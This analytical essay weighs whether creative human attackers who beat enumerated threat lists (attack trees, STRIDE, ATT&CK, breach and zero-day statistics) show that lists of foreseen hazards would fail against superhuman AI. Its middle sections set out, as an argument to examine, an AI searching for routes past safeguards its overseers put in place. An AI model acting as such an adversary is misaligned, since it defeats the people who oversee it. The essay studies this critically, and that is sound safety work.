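# Creative human attackers against enumerated threat models, and what they suggest about superhuman AI

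## Threat models and the argument from hackers to AI

Threat modelling is the part of computer security in which defenders work out, before anyone attacks, what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. The resulting threat model states what they are protecting, from whom, what the attacker can do, and what they assume to be safe. Some definitions are narrower. *Security Principles*, the textbook for Berkeley's CS 161 course, includes only who the attacker is and what resources that person has. In practice, many threat models are threat lists, which set out the expected attacks with a defence for each.

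Skilled attackers have sometimes succeeded with methods that were not on the defenders' list of expected attacks. Several writers on AI risk treat those episodes as evidence about superhuman AI, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including finding strategies. They argue that if defenders could not list in advance what human hackers would do, nobody can list what such a system might do. The strength of this evidence depends on how defenders make their lists and how those lists can fall short.

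### Building a threat model for a bank login

Adam Shostack, a consultant who teaches threat modeling, reduces the work to four questions in *Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2017): what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether the team did all this well. Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, later began the "What is threat modeling?" section of the *Threat Modeling Manifesto* with almost the same four questions.

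At a bank whose customers log in through a website, the staff answer the first question by drawing the system: a customer, a web application, a password database, and the two connections between them. Shostack prefers to start from the drawing because other starting points, such as attackers or assumptions, "may be harder to enumerate or differentiate".

The second question is the hard one, and defenders have tools for it. One is the attack tree, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier brought to a wide readership. The idea is older: according to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), it goes back to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991, and more than 30 related methods had appeared by the time of the survey. As Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explains, the attacker's goal sits at the root and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches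 are alternatives, of which the attacker needs only one. Others are joint steps, and the attacker needs them all. For the bank, with invented prices:

- Log in as a chosen customer (any one of these)
  - Learn the password (any one of these)
    - Show the customer a fake login page: $50
    - Plant a program on the customer's computer that records typing: $300
    - Copy the bank's password database: $20,000
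  - Have the call centre reset the login (both of these)
    - Find out the customer's personal details: $40
    - Talk a clerk into resetting the login and registering a new phone: $200

Two rules give the costs higher up the tree. A set of alternatives costs as much as its cheapest member, and a set of joint steps costs their sum. Learning the password therefore costs $50, the call-centre route costs $240, and the whole goal costs $50. Suppose the bank starts sending a one-time code to the customer's phone, which raises the cost of the fake page to $400 and of the planted program to $900. The goal then costs only $240, because the thief switches to the call centre. Schneier's example of a safe shows the same effect. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Raising that person's pay enough to push the bribe to $80,000 raises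 the cost of the attack only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make threats.

The branches of the tree that a defender must guard also depend on who is attacking. Organised criminals will bribe and blackmail, but bored graduate students usually will not. Schneier drew a tree for PGP, an e-mail encryption program, and found that the length of the encryption key, which users worried about most, hardly mattered because recording the victim's keystrokes was far easier than breaking the code.

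Schneier's method for building an attack tree is to write down the goals, try to think of every attack on each, work down the branches, and then give the tree to someone else to add more, perhaps over several months. Schneier concedes that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". The calculated cost of reaching a goal is the cost of the cheapest attack that someone thought of. A forgotten attack can make the real cost lower but never higher, so the calculated cost is an upper bound.

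The other common tool is STRIDE, a checklist that two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, set out in *The Threats to Our Products* (1999), a memo to the company's product teams. It sorts threats into six categories, whose initials form its name. The table applies the categories to the bank and lists the usual defences Shostack gives for each.

| Category | At the bank login | Usual defences |
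|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A thief poses as the customer with a stolen password | Multi-factor authentication, digital signatures |
| Tampering | Someone alters a payment order on its way to the bank | Permissions, digital signatures |
| Repudiation | A user makes a transfer, denies it, and the bank has no record | Secure logging and auditing |
| Information disclosure | An outsider reads the password database | Encryption, permissions |
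| Denial of service | A flood of bogus requests keeps customers out | Filtering, quotas |
| Elevation of privilege | An ordinary user gains an administrator's powers | Permissions, input validation |

Defenders ask which categories apply to each part of the drawing. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a teaching chart based on Shostack's textbook, assigns two categories to an outside party such as the customer, all six to a running program, four to a data store (one with a question mark), and three to a data connection. The bank's five-part drawing thus yields 2 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 18 questions. The procedure is so regular that Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) describes the list of potential threats as "automatically determined" once the drawing exists.

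Kohnfelder and Garg were more cautious about their own scheme. After the six categories they added several dangers that software alone could not fully address. One was the rogue administrator, against whom they thought very little could be done. Another, "trust abuse", was harm done by software from a trusted source such as Microsoft itself. They also observed that most security designs take the physical safety of the machine for granted. This is a trust assumption, something a defence relies on without checking. Shostack advises writing down every "I assume" that comes up during the exercise and checking afterwards whether it was true.

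### Three grades of surprise

An attacker who gets past the list uses an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. Vulnerabilities are grouped by attack class, a family of attacks that share one mechanism. An attack can surprise the defenders in three ways, which have very different implications for the list.

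The mildest is a new instance, a previously unknown flaw of a class already on the list. The bank's list includes thieves typing database commands into web forms in the hope that the application will run them. The bank checks its forms for this, but its programmers overlook one field and a thief finds it.

An omitted class is an attack mechanism that somebody had described publicly but the defenders left out. Suppose the bank's staff apply the six categories only to their own drawing, and thieves hide malicious code in an update from the bank's software supplier. The staff miss the attack because the supplier isn't on the drawing. They would have caught it if they had read more or made a wider drawing.

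A new class of attack uses a mechanism that nobody had publicly described. Before anyone had published the idea that timing leaks secrets, a thief who worked out passwords from tiny differences in a login page's response time would have surprised every bank, even those whose security staff had read all the published research.

More careful programming deals with new instances of known classes of attack, and a longer list deals with known classes that were omitted. Neither helps against a new class, where the only protection is a defence that does not depend on how the attack works. A run of successful break-ins that consists entirely of new instances would therefore be weak evidence about whether people can list threats in advance.

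The grading is awkward because it depends on the date and on how broadly classes are defined. The timing trick becomes an omitted class the day after someone publishes it. STRIDE's six categories name effects, so reading a secret from response times counts as "information disclosure" like any other leak. With categories that broad, almost no attack is new, and the list is nearly complete only because it leaves out the mechanism. If classes are narrow enough, every attack is its own class. Sorting by mechanism is a middle course, though some cases will be borderline.

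### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that making better lists of threats is only the easier half of the defender's skill. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional published by MIRI, he uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining attacks, including weird and clever ones, and blocking each. Security mindset also requires looking for mistakes in one's own assumptions and resting the defence on as few of them as possible.

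In the password file example, a bank's computer has to check that a customer typed the right password, and the obvious way is to store everyone's password and compare. An ordinary paranoid programmer pictures a thief reading the file and hides it in a specially protected part of the disk. Then the programmer encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer must be able to decrypt the file to use it, so the key is on the machine too, and a thief may find both. The programmer could encrypt the key as well, and go on until there are seven keys in seven places. The extra keys add little protection because the thefts are not independent events. Someone who has found a way to read the disk directly, underneath the file system, can read all seven. Each additional piece of hiding code may also contain a flaw that lets the thief in.

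Somebody with security mindset is bothered by the assumption that nobody can read the file, and looks for a design that doesn't depend on it. The standard solution is to store a one-way hash of each password, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When a customer logs in, the computer hashes what the customer typed and compares the result with the stored hash. If a thief copies the file, nothing in it will work as a password on the login page.

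Hashing the passwords cuts the branch of the bank's attack tree that runs through the password database. It protects equally against a new instance of a known class of file theft, a class the threat model omitted, and a class nobody has thought of yet. The defence now depends on a different assumption, that nobody can reverse the hash function. Yudkowsky does not present this as complete security. A customer may still choose "password" as a password, and a hostile program may read the password from the computer's memory just after the customer types it. Yudkowsky would also keep the file hidden, in case someone secretly breaks the hash, and would "salt" each password by adding random text before hashing, which makes weak passwords harder to recover. He welcomes such extra layers behind one main defence that should hold by itself. Having fewer assumptions is not always better, since two true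 assumptions are better than one false one.

Yudkowsky takes a second example, which involves no clever thief, from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies used to send automatic e-mails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A person with security mindset would notice the assumption that those replies go nowhere and redesign the system so that its safety doesn't depend on that assumption, whereas an ordinary paranoid would ask how likely it was that anyone would register the domain.

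The term "security mindset" comes from Schneier, who used it for the whole outlook. Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* that he made the division into two levels himself. The philanthropist in the dialogue objects that the difference looks like one of degree. The reply is that real categories are often fuzzy and the distinction is useful either way.

In *Security Mindset*, a practitioner who writes as elspood, and who has attacked and defended systems for a living since September 2000, describes an organisation that hires elspood every year to test its website. Every year elspood reports the same vulnerability, which lets an attacker plant code in pages that other users will see. Each time, the organisation's programmers write a more elaborate filter to catch the particular attack in the last report. They never make the general repair, which is to encode whatever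 the site displays so that browsers cannot run it as code. "An intelligent adversary just finds the next attack that's not on your blacklist," elspood writes.

elspood is less hostile to lists than that sentence suggests. Programmers needed many examples of this attack before anyone understood the correct fix, so elspood advises people to keep making lists well past the point where they seem useful. Development teams under elspood's guidance had to write at least three "abuser stories", accounts of how someone might misuse a feature, for every feature they planned. After years of trying to eliminate whole classes of vulnerability, elspood had found solutions that worked at scale for roughly 80% of those in web applications. One solution eliminated buffer overflows, in which too much input spills into neighbouring memory, by denying programmers direct access to memory management. elspood expects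 advanced AI to be harder, and thinks it will probably be impossible to list even every category of failure.

### Why a search finds what chance does not

Programmers test their work, and a system may run for years without trouble. Yudkowsky uses a calculation to show why that record says so little about an attack. Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, each with two possible values, so there are 2^8000 different inputs, or about 10^2400. Suppose that 10^100 of these make the program misbehave. That is a vastly larger number than the count of atoms in the observable universe, yet as a share of all inputs it is

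10^100 / 10^2400 = 1 / 10^2300.

If the program received a billion random inputs a second, the first bad one would take about 10^2291 seconds to appear on average. The universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Ordinary use will almost certainly never produce a bad input if it has nothing to do with where the bad inputs lie.

A fault this rare is comparable to one that appears only when about 958 of the thousand bytes hold exactly the right values. Random draws would almost never trigger it, but an attacker who reads the program and sees which values it reacts to can enter them on the first day. Success depends on how much the attacker can learn from the program's structure, so a search may find a bad input but is not guaranteed to.

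The figure of 10^100 is hypothetical. Yudkowsky adds that if a system has no bad inputs at all, the attacker's intelligence makes no difference. The philanthropist in the dialogue concludes that the danger comes from facing an opponent who may be cleverer than the programmer, and the professional calls this almost right. The danger comes from something selecting for unusual outcomes. Malice is one reason for such selection, but any strong search for a way to reach a goal could have the same effect.

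### The argument in four premises

In *AI safety mindset*, last updated in August 2017, Yudkowsky and co-authors write that computer security must withstand intelligent opponents who look for any flaw, and that AI safety deals with systems potentially smarter than their makers, which may find unforeseen ways to optimise whatever they are optimising. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, also makes this comparison, likening the control of a superintelligence to unforgiving kinds of engineering such as space probes, nuclear reactors and cybersecurity. Security defences have to hold in every exotic case an intelligent opponent might exploit, and here the opponent could be the AI itself.

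None of these writers sets the argument out in numbered steps. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

1. Skilled attackers have often beaten defences that rested on threat lists.
2. They did it by means that the lists lacked.
3. A superhuman AI could stand where an attacker stands, searching for a way past measures that people had put in place.
4. It would be at least as inventive as the human attackers.

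The conclusion is that safety measures tied to a list of foreseen hazards would miss some of what such a system could do.

The writers rely on different parts of the argument. elspood's evidence, drawn from one career in software, concerns the failures of lists. Yudkowsky's dialogue is mostly about why a search finds options that its opponents never imagined. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* emphasizes inventiveness. Kraus reports its claim that a superintelligence could use science people do not yet have to discover strategies no human can currently anticipate. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the book's analogy with Stockfish, a strong chess program that anyone can predict will beat a human player, although nobody can predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence an "easy call" and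 the details hard to predict.

Their own conclusion, that everyone would die, is much stronger than the one above and needs further premises about what an AI would want and whether it could get it. The four premises concern only the coverage of lists, so they don't apply to safeguards that, like the password hash, hold whatever route the system takes. In the 2017 dialogue, Yudkowsky recommends a safeguard of this kind, which lets an AI use only the methods its operators have approved instead of banning the methods they have thought to forbid.

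AI developers do rely on lists. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model without extra safeguards could contribute to severe harm. The September 2025 version has levels for help with weapons of mass destruction, for cyberattacks, for the acceleration of AI research and, for the first time, for harmful manipulation of people. It also takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The company tests its models against the levels and ties safeguards to each, such as tighter security around the model or limits on its release. The levels are therefore a threat list in the sense used for the bank, a set of expected hazards with a defence for each. If the conclusion holds, a sufficiently inventive system could do serious harm without crossing any of these levels.

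## What attackers use in real breaches

The second premise, that skilled attackers got in by means the defenders' lists lacked, depends partly on how break-ins happen. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the nineteenth in a yearly series from the American telecommunications company, provides evidence on this. Almost a hundred organisations, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurers, send Verizon anonymised cases. Verizon's analysts add their own investigations and publicly disclosed incidents, then use one vocabulary to record who acted in each case, what they did, which asset they hit and what harm followed. They call an event a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised.

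The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, from November 1, 2024 to October 31, 2025. The breaches aren't a random sample, since the contributors change over time and countries differ in what they require victims to disclose.

Verizon looked at how the intruder first got in for about 20,000 of these breaches, excluding those that staff caused by mistake or misuse. In 31%, the intruder exploited a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Stolen credentials, such as passwords, fell from 22% to 13% and were no longer the most common way in. Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get someone to click, accounted for 16%. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker talks to the victim directly under a false story, often by telephone.

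Part of this shift comes from Verizon's decision to track pretexting as a separate entry point this year. Without that change, stolen credentials would stand at 16%. Verizon also collected far more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. This may have raised the share for vulnerabilities, because such campaigns often use one exploit against many victims. Stolen credentials still appear at some stage of 39% of breaches, more than any other entry method.

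Any competent threat list for a company would include all four of these methods, so on this evidence most intruders got in by a method that such a list would already cover.

### Known flaws and slow repairs

How well defenders act on their lists is easiest to measure for software flaws, because the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Verizon combined scans from more than 13,000 organisations to track the catalogued flaws found on their machines. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before. They left 16% unfixed and fixed the rest on only some machines. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

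Verizon mostly blames the workload. The median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to deal with, up from 11 a year earlier. In every year from 2022 to 2025, 60% to 70% of individual instances were still open a week after detection, regardless of volume or the organisation's experience. Verizon suggests that this may be close to the fastest anyone can patch.

The 31% figure counts patched and unpatched flaws together, so we can't tell from it how many of those breaches involved a flaw that already had a patch. The nearest evidence is a study of the catalogue itself. Of 1,526 listed flaws, 991 were detectably exploited in the preceding twelve months, and attackers targeted nearly half of these on an average of 96% of days. Four-fifths of this persistently targeted group had been in the public register of vulnerabilities since before 2024, so victims had had about two years' notice.

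This makes it likely that patching could have prevented a large part of the 31%. We can't get an exact percentage from the study because it counts flaws and attempts, and a criminal's scanner can try a 2019 flaw on every address on the internet each day without breaking into anything.

### Ninety zero-days and twenty thousand breaches

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record 100 in 2023. The count comes from Google's threat intelligence group, which combines its own investigations with public reporting.

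The count of 90 zero-days doesn't show how many of Verizon's breaches involved one, because a single flaw can be used against many companies. Thirty-one percent of 20,000 breaches is about 6,200. Zero-days would explain 1.5% of those if each had led to one breach, and all of them if each had led to 69. The actual number of breaches per zero-day varies enormously. In 2025 one extortion group used previously unknown flaws in Oracle's business software weeks before a patch was available, then e-mailed executives at numerous companies to say it had their data. Spyware makers, by contrast, chained three or more zero-days together to get into a single phone, whose owner is unlikely to appear in a count of company breaches. A flaw can also begin as a zero-day and do most of its damage after the patch is out.

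Nearly all of the 2025 zero-days were previously unknown flaws of a known kind. Around 35% were memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Many others were injection flaws, where the system runs an attacker's input as a command, or failures to check who is allowed to do what. Charrier and colleagues call these problems known and pervasive. Programmers have understood memory corruption for decades. Verizon notes that a famous tutorial on exploiting it dates from 1996, and that 89% of the organisations it scanned still had such flaws to patch.

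One case from 2025, in Android's runtime (the part of the system that runs apps), is harder to grade. An attacker who had already taken over the part of Chrome that displays web pages could send the operating system a malicious object packed inside a notification. Unpacking it corrupted memory in a service with system-level privileges. Charrier and colleagues say the class of bug and the route of attack may be new to the public, though they had earlier seen attackers use the same route with a related type of bug. The attack still relied on memory corruption, so a defence that ruled out memory corruption in general would have stopped it.

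For the first time since Google began counting, makers of commercial spyware, who sell phone-hacking tools to governments, accounted for more of the attributed zero-days than traditional state espionage groups did. Espionage groups linked to China used at least ten. Financially motivated groups used nine, two of them in operations that ended in ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. By comparison, Verizon found ransomware in 48% of all breaches.

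### Variants of old bugs

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, used to review how original each year's zero-days were. The reviews are several years old, but few other public counts address the question so directly. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that a quarter of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. Better patches might have prevented them.

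The total rose to 58 in 2021. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, judged that only two were novel, one for the sophistication of its exploit and the other for its use of logic errors to escape the "sandbox" that confines a program. The first was an attack on iPhones by NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. It hid inside an image file and used the phone's own picture-decompression steps to assemble a small working computer that carried out the rest of the attack. Probably no threat list included that technique. But the attack began with an integer overflow, a decades-old class of flaw in which a miscalculated number leads a program to write past the end of its memory.

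Variants then made up a larger share of zero-days. Of 18 that came to light in the first half of 2022, at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, according to Stone (2022). For the whole year, Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports 17 variants among 41 zero-days, and over a fifth of the 41 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 and 2021. Some variants arose because a patch closed one path to a bug and left another open. In one case Stone (2022) describes, a flaw in Apple's browser engine was completely fixed in 2013, but later code changes reintroduced it, and attackers were using it by 2022.

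A variant resembles a specific earlier bug. The remaining 24 zero-days of 2022 were not variants, but most of them could still be ordinary new instances of familiar kinds of bug. Counting only variants as known understates how much of what the attackers used was familiar.

### Why cheap methods win

Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, explains the variants by saying that "attackers will take the path of least resistance". Similarly, in Schneier's attack tree, a goal costs only as much as its cheapest branch. The tree leaves out how much the attacker earns.

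In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft Research tried to explain why most internet users escape harm even though most neglect security. They argued that a criminal who attacks millions of people needs a method that is profitable on average across all of them. A method that would work on one careless person may not earn enough to justify trying it on everybody, so many real vulnerabilities go unused.

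Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turn this into mathematics. Their attacker pays a large fixed cost to develop an exploit and very little to keep using it. The exploit then loses value as people patch. If N machines exist and a fraction θ of them have the flaw, the number still open to attack after time t is

N × θ × e^(−λt),

where λ is the speed of patching. The attacker's question is when to pay for a new exploit. The answer comes later if the new exploit is expensive, and sooner if each victim is worth more or if the new exploit opens up many machines that the old one cannot reach.

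Suppose, with invented figures, that an exploit works on a million machines at release, that each campaign makes criminals $0.50 per machine, and that owners patch 90% of the machines within six months. A campaign brings in $500,000 at release, about $158,000 after three months and $50,000 after six. A new exploit for a different flaw would again work on a million machines. Criminals looking one campaign ahead should switch when the old exploit would bring in less than $500,000 minus the price of the new one.

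| Price of the new exploit | Profit from its first campaign | When to switch |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (old code, lightly altered) | $490,000 | After less than two days |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | After about four months |
| $1,000,000 | A loss of $500,000 | Never |

Allodi and colleagues found this pattern in records of real attacks on more than a million computers protected by Symantec, an antivirus company, covering up to three years. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploits. For around 800 days after an attack, a computer was more likely to be hit by a repeat of it than by a new one. Attackers also rarely used two exploits against one version of a program, since the second would reach no new machines. The one exception was in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was a rearranged copy of the first and took almost no effort to make, as in the top row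 of the table.

With all its controls, the model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks reached, and the data are from 2013 or earlier. Allodi and colleagues mention an alternative explanation, that very few people have the skill to write exploits, but they doubt it because several sellers compete in the underground markets.

A state or a spyware vendor makes the same calculation with different numbers. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought zero-days for resale, publicly offered up to $2.5 million for a method of taking over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Prices for ordinary flaws are far lower. A criminal making $0.50 per machine would need five million victims to recover $2.5 million. But an intelligence service may value the contents of one minister's phone at $10 million. If that phone is fully patched, older exploits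 won't work on it, so the service would gain $7.5 million in value by buying the zero-day and nothing from the cheaper options. A spyware vendor can gain even more by selling the same exploit to many governments.

Buyers like these also have a reason to use a zero-day sparingly, because each use could expose it. Once the maker issues a patch, the exploit starts losing value like any other. Criminals who want to hit many targets would reveal the zero-day in their first campaign.

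### Whether lists suffice if known techniques dominate

Every figure so far describes attacks that somebody detected. Most of those intruders used familiar methods, and most of the zero-days belonged to old classes, but this doesn't show that a list of known techniques, properly acted on, would be enough against the attacks nobody detected.

Two studies suggest how long that can take. *Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș of Symantec's research laboratory, searched records of files on 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. It found 18 such flaws, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. The method cannot find an exploit that is still secret, because it depends on the flaw eventually becoming public.

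For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. The average exploit survived for 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. The survival times measure how long a flaw stays secret, whether or not anyone is using it, so they are not directly comparable with the 312 days.

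The bias probably makes novel attacks look rarer than they are, possibly by a large margin. Detection tools look largely for things that resemble earlier attacks, so they should be more likely to miss a new method than a familiar one. Of the 58 zero-days detected in 2021, two were novel, or about 3%. If defenders caught half of the ordinary zero-days that year but only one in twenty of the novel ones, the true numbers would have been 112 ordinary and 40 novel, and the novel share would have been 26%. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the 3% can't be treated as the true share.

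There are signs that public counts miss some attacks. The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* reports that no "zero-click" attack, which needs no action from the victim, became public in 2022, although experts knew several attackers were using them. Charrier and colleagues warn that their count of 14 zero-days in edge devices, such as the routers and firewalls at the border of a network, is probably too low because most such devices can't run detection software.

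The objection applies much less to most crime. A gang that encrypts a company's files and demands money has to reveal itself, so the company learns of the breach even if its investigators get the entry point wrong. Ransomware accounts for nearly half of the breaches in Verizon's data, and for those the finding that intruders mostly use known methods is fairly safe. The data support very few conclusions about espionage, which succeeds when nobody notices.

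Even a complete record of breaches wouldn't show everything attackers can do, because an attacker who can still get in through a two-year-old flaw has no reason to use anything else. The breach data therefore weaken the premise that attackers usually succeed by means missing from the list, but they don't establish that a fully enforced list would stop them. Google's figures suggest that attackers may change targets and methods when the easy routes close. Browsers were the main target of zero-days in 2021 and 2022. After their makers hardened them, browsers' share fell below 10% in 2025, though better concealment by attackers may account for some of the fall. Operating systems' share rose to 44%, and attackers targeting mobile phones chained more flaws together or found new ways around the latest barriers.

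How far attackers go in that direction depends on the cost of a new exploit. Allodi and colleagues point out that if that cost falls to zero, their work-averse attacker becomes the all-powerful attacker of traditional security theory, who can use any flaw at any time. Verizon similarly cautions that its forecasts of which old flaws will return assume attackers can build and maintain only so many exploits at once, and that AI tools could overturn this assumption.

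## Growth of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue

A threat list that covers this year's attacks may miss next year's. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what defenders have seen intruders do in computers and networks, is the best record for measuring how quickly such a list goes out of date. MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, first published the catalogue in 2015 and has kept the old versions. Many companies use it as a starting point for their own threat lists.

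### Tactics, techniques and sub-techniques

The catalogue grew out of exercises on part of MITRE's own network. One team imitated known hacking groups while another tried to detect them, and both needed a common list of attackers' behaviour. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes three levels in the list. A tactic is a short-term goal, such as getting hold of passwords. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as copying stored passwords from a machine the attacker already controls. A sub-technique is a more specific version, such as reading them from the memory of the Windows process that checks logins. MITRE also records who has used each technique or sub-technique and with what program, but doesn't count these examples as entries. At the bank with the fake login page, the tactic would be Initial Access, the technique Phishing, and the sub-technique phishing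 by link.

Strom and colleagues place ATT&CK between broad schemes such as STRIDE, which don't describe individual actions, and exploit databases, which list single flaws. A zero-day in a web server normally adds nothing to the catalogue, because the technique "Exploit Public-Facing Application" already covers it. Growth in ATT&CK can reveal kinds of behaviour defenders had left out, but hardly any new instances of kinds already listed.

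Strom and colleagues also warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Some entries describe things that staff do every day, such as logging in with a valid account, so an alarm for each would be useless.

### Why the catalogue runs behind attackers

Anyone can propose an entry, but MITRE's *Contribute* page requires evidence that real attackers have used the behaviour, and no existing entry may already cover it. MITRE turns down techniques that are hypothetical, have worked only in a laboratory, or have been used only by red teams, people hired to attack a system to test it. The written policy was once looser. Strom and colleagues wrote that MITRE also drew on research into techniques that attackers were likely to adopt.

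ATT&CK's current rule excludes, by design, attack classes that researchers have published but nobody has caught an attacker using. Defenders who copy the catalogue without adding to it will therefore leave out some published attack classes.

Before a technique used in an attack enters ATT&CK, somebody has to detect the attack and usually publish an account of it, and MITRE has to accept the evidence. The technique then appears in the next release, and releases come out roughly every six months. Strom and colleagues say that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public.

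Campaigns can take a long time to enter the catalogue. MirrorFace, an espionage group, attacked targets in Japan and Central Europe between June and September 2024, and security researchers published accounts in November 2024 and March 2025. *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, kept by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs with partner companies, lists the campaign as added in version 19. That version came out in April 2026, about nineteen months after the attacks ended. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* dates an AI-assisted campaign against Mexican government agencies to between December 2025 and February 2026. MITRE appears to have added it more quickly, in October 2026, eight months after it ended. Both entries are for campaigns, so the catalogue may already have included the techniques they used.

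### From 96 entries to 706

The table follows Enterprise, the largest ATT&CK matrix, which covers company networks. Mobile phones and industrial equipment have separate matrices. The 2015 count comes from Strom and colleagues, and the 2022 count comes from *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023), in which the security research firm Cyentia reviewed threat reports. The other counts come from the release notes in MITRE's *Updates* for July 2020, October 2025, April 2026 and October 2026.

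| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 (first public release) | 9 | 96 | none | 96 |
| October 2019 (version 6) | 12 | 266 | none | 266 |
| July 2020 (version 7) | 12 | 156 | 272 | 428 |
| October 2022 (version 12) | 14 | 193 | 401 | 594 |
| October 2025 (version 18) | 14 | 216 | 475 | 691 |
| April 2026 (version 19) | 15 | 222 | 475 | 697 |
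| October 2026 (version 20) | 15 | 227 | 479 | 706 |

Between versions 6 and 7, the number of techniques fell by 110, while the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques rose by 162. Both changes had little to do with attackers and came mainly from MITRE sorting the old list into techniques and sub-techniques. Abuse of the Windows program Rundll32, for example, had been its own technique and became one of several sub-techniques for running code through a program that Windows trusts.

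Growth rates therefore make sense only on one side of the restructuring or the other. The annual rate is

(entries at the end ÷ entries at the start)^(1 ÷ years) − 1,

and with the dates in MITRE's *Version History* it comes to:

| Period | Growth in entries | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 to October 2019 | 96 to 266 | 26% |
| July 2020 to October 2022 | 428 to 594 | 15% |
| October 2022 to October 2025 | 594 to 691 | 5% |
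| October 2025 to October 2026 | 691 to 706 | 2% |

In the latest half-year, from April to October 2026, the catalogue grew by nine entries. That is 1.3%, or 2.8% at an annual rate.

The number of techniques, excluding sub-techniques, doesn't show the same slowdown. It rose from 216 to 227 in the past year, about 5%, compared with just under 4% a year over the three years before. But version 19 reorganised part of the matrix and probably reclassified some sub-techniques as techniques.

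### What made it grow

Much of the growth came from MITRE covering more kinds of technology. The first release covered only Windows. MITRE added Mac and Linux in 2017 and cloud services in October 2019, when it added or updated 36 techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2019) notes that few cloud incidents had become public, so almost all the ideas came from outside contributors. Network devices followed in October 2020, according to MITRE's *Archived Changelog*. The same release absorbed a separate catalogue of what attackers do before they break in, which brought two more tactics. In April 2025, MITRE added ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one machine. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reports that the new techniques of October 2025 concerned cloud databases and the systems that companies use to build and run software.

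Some additions filled long-standing gaps. Until 2019 the catalogue concentrated on the theft of information and had no tactic for destroying data or locking it up, although ransomware was by then an established criminal business. MITRE's *Updates* for April 2019 added such a tactic, Impact, with 14 techniques.

Reclassification also changes the totals, as it did in 2020. In April 2026 MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth covers hiding, such as disguising a malicious file as a harmless one, and Defense Impairment covers damaging the defences, such as switching off antivirus software.

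Version 19 shows how much of a release can be reclassification. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* has 23 added entries, yet the total rose by only six, so MITRE must have retired 17 older ones. The added entries sort roughly as follows:

| Cause | Entries | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassification | 18 | Disabling security tools, clearing logs, changing firewall rules, impersonation, social engineering |
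| New platform | 0 | |
| Recent behaviour, listed late | 5 | Use of public AI services, generated content (three entries), code hidden in invisible characters |

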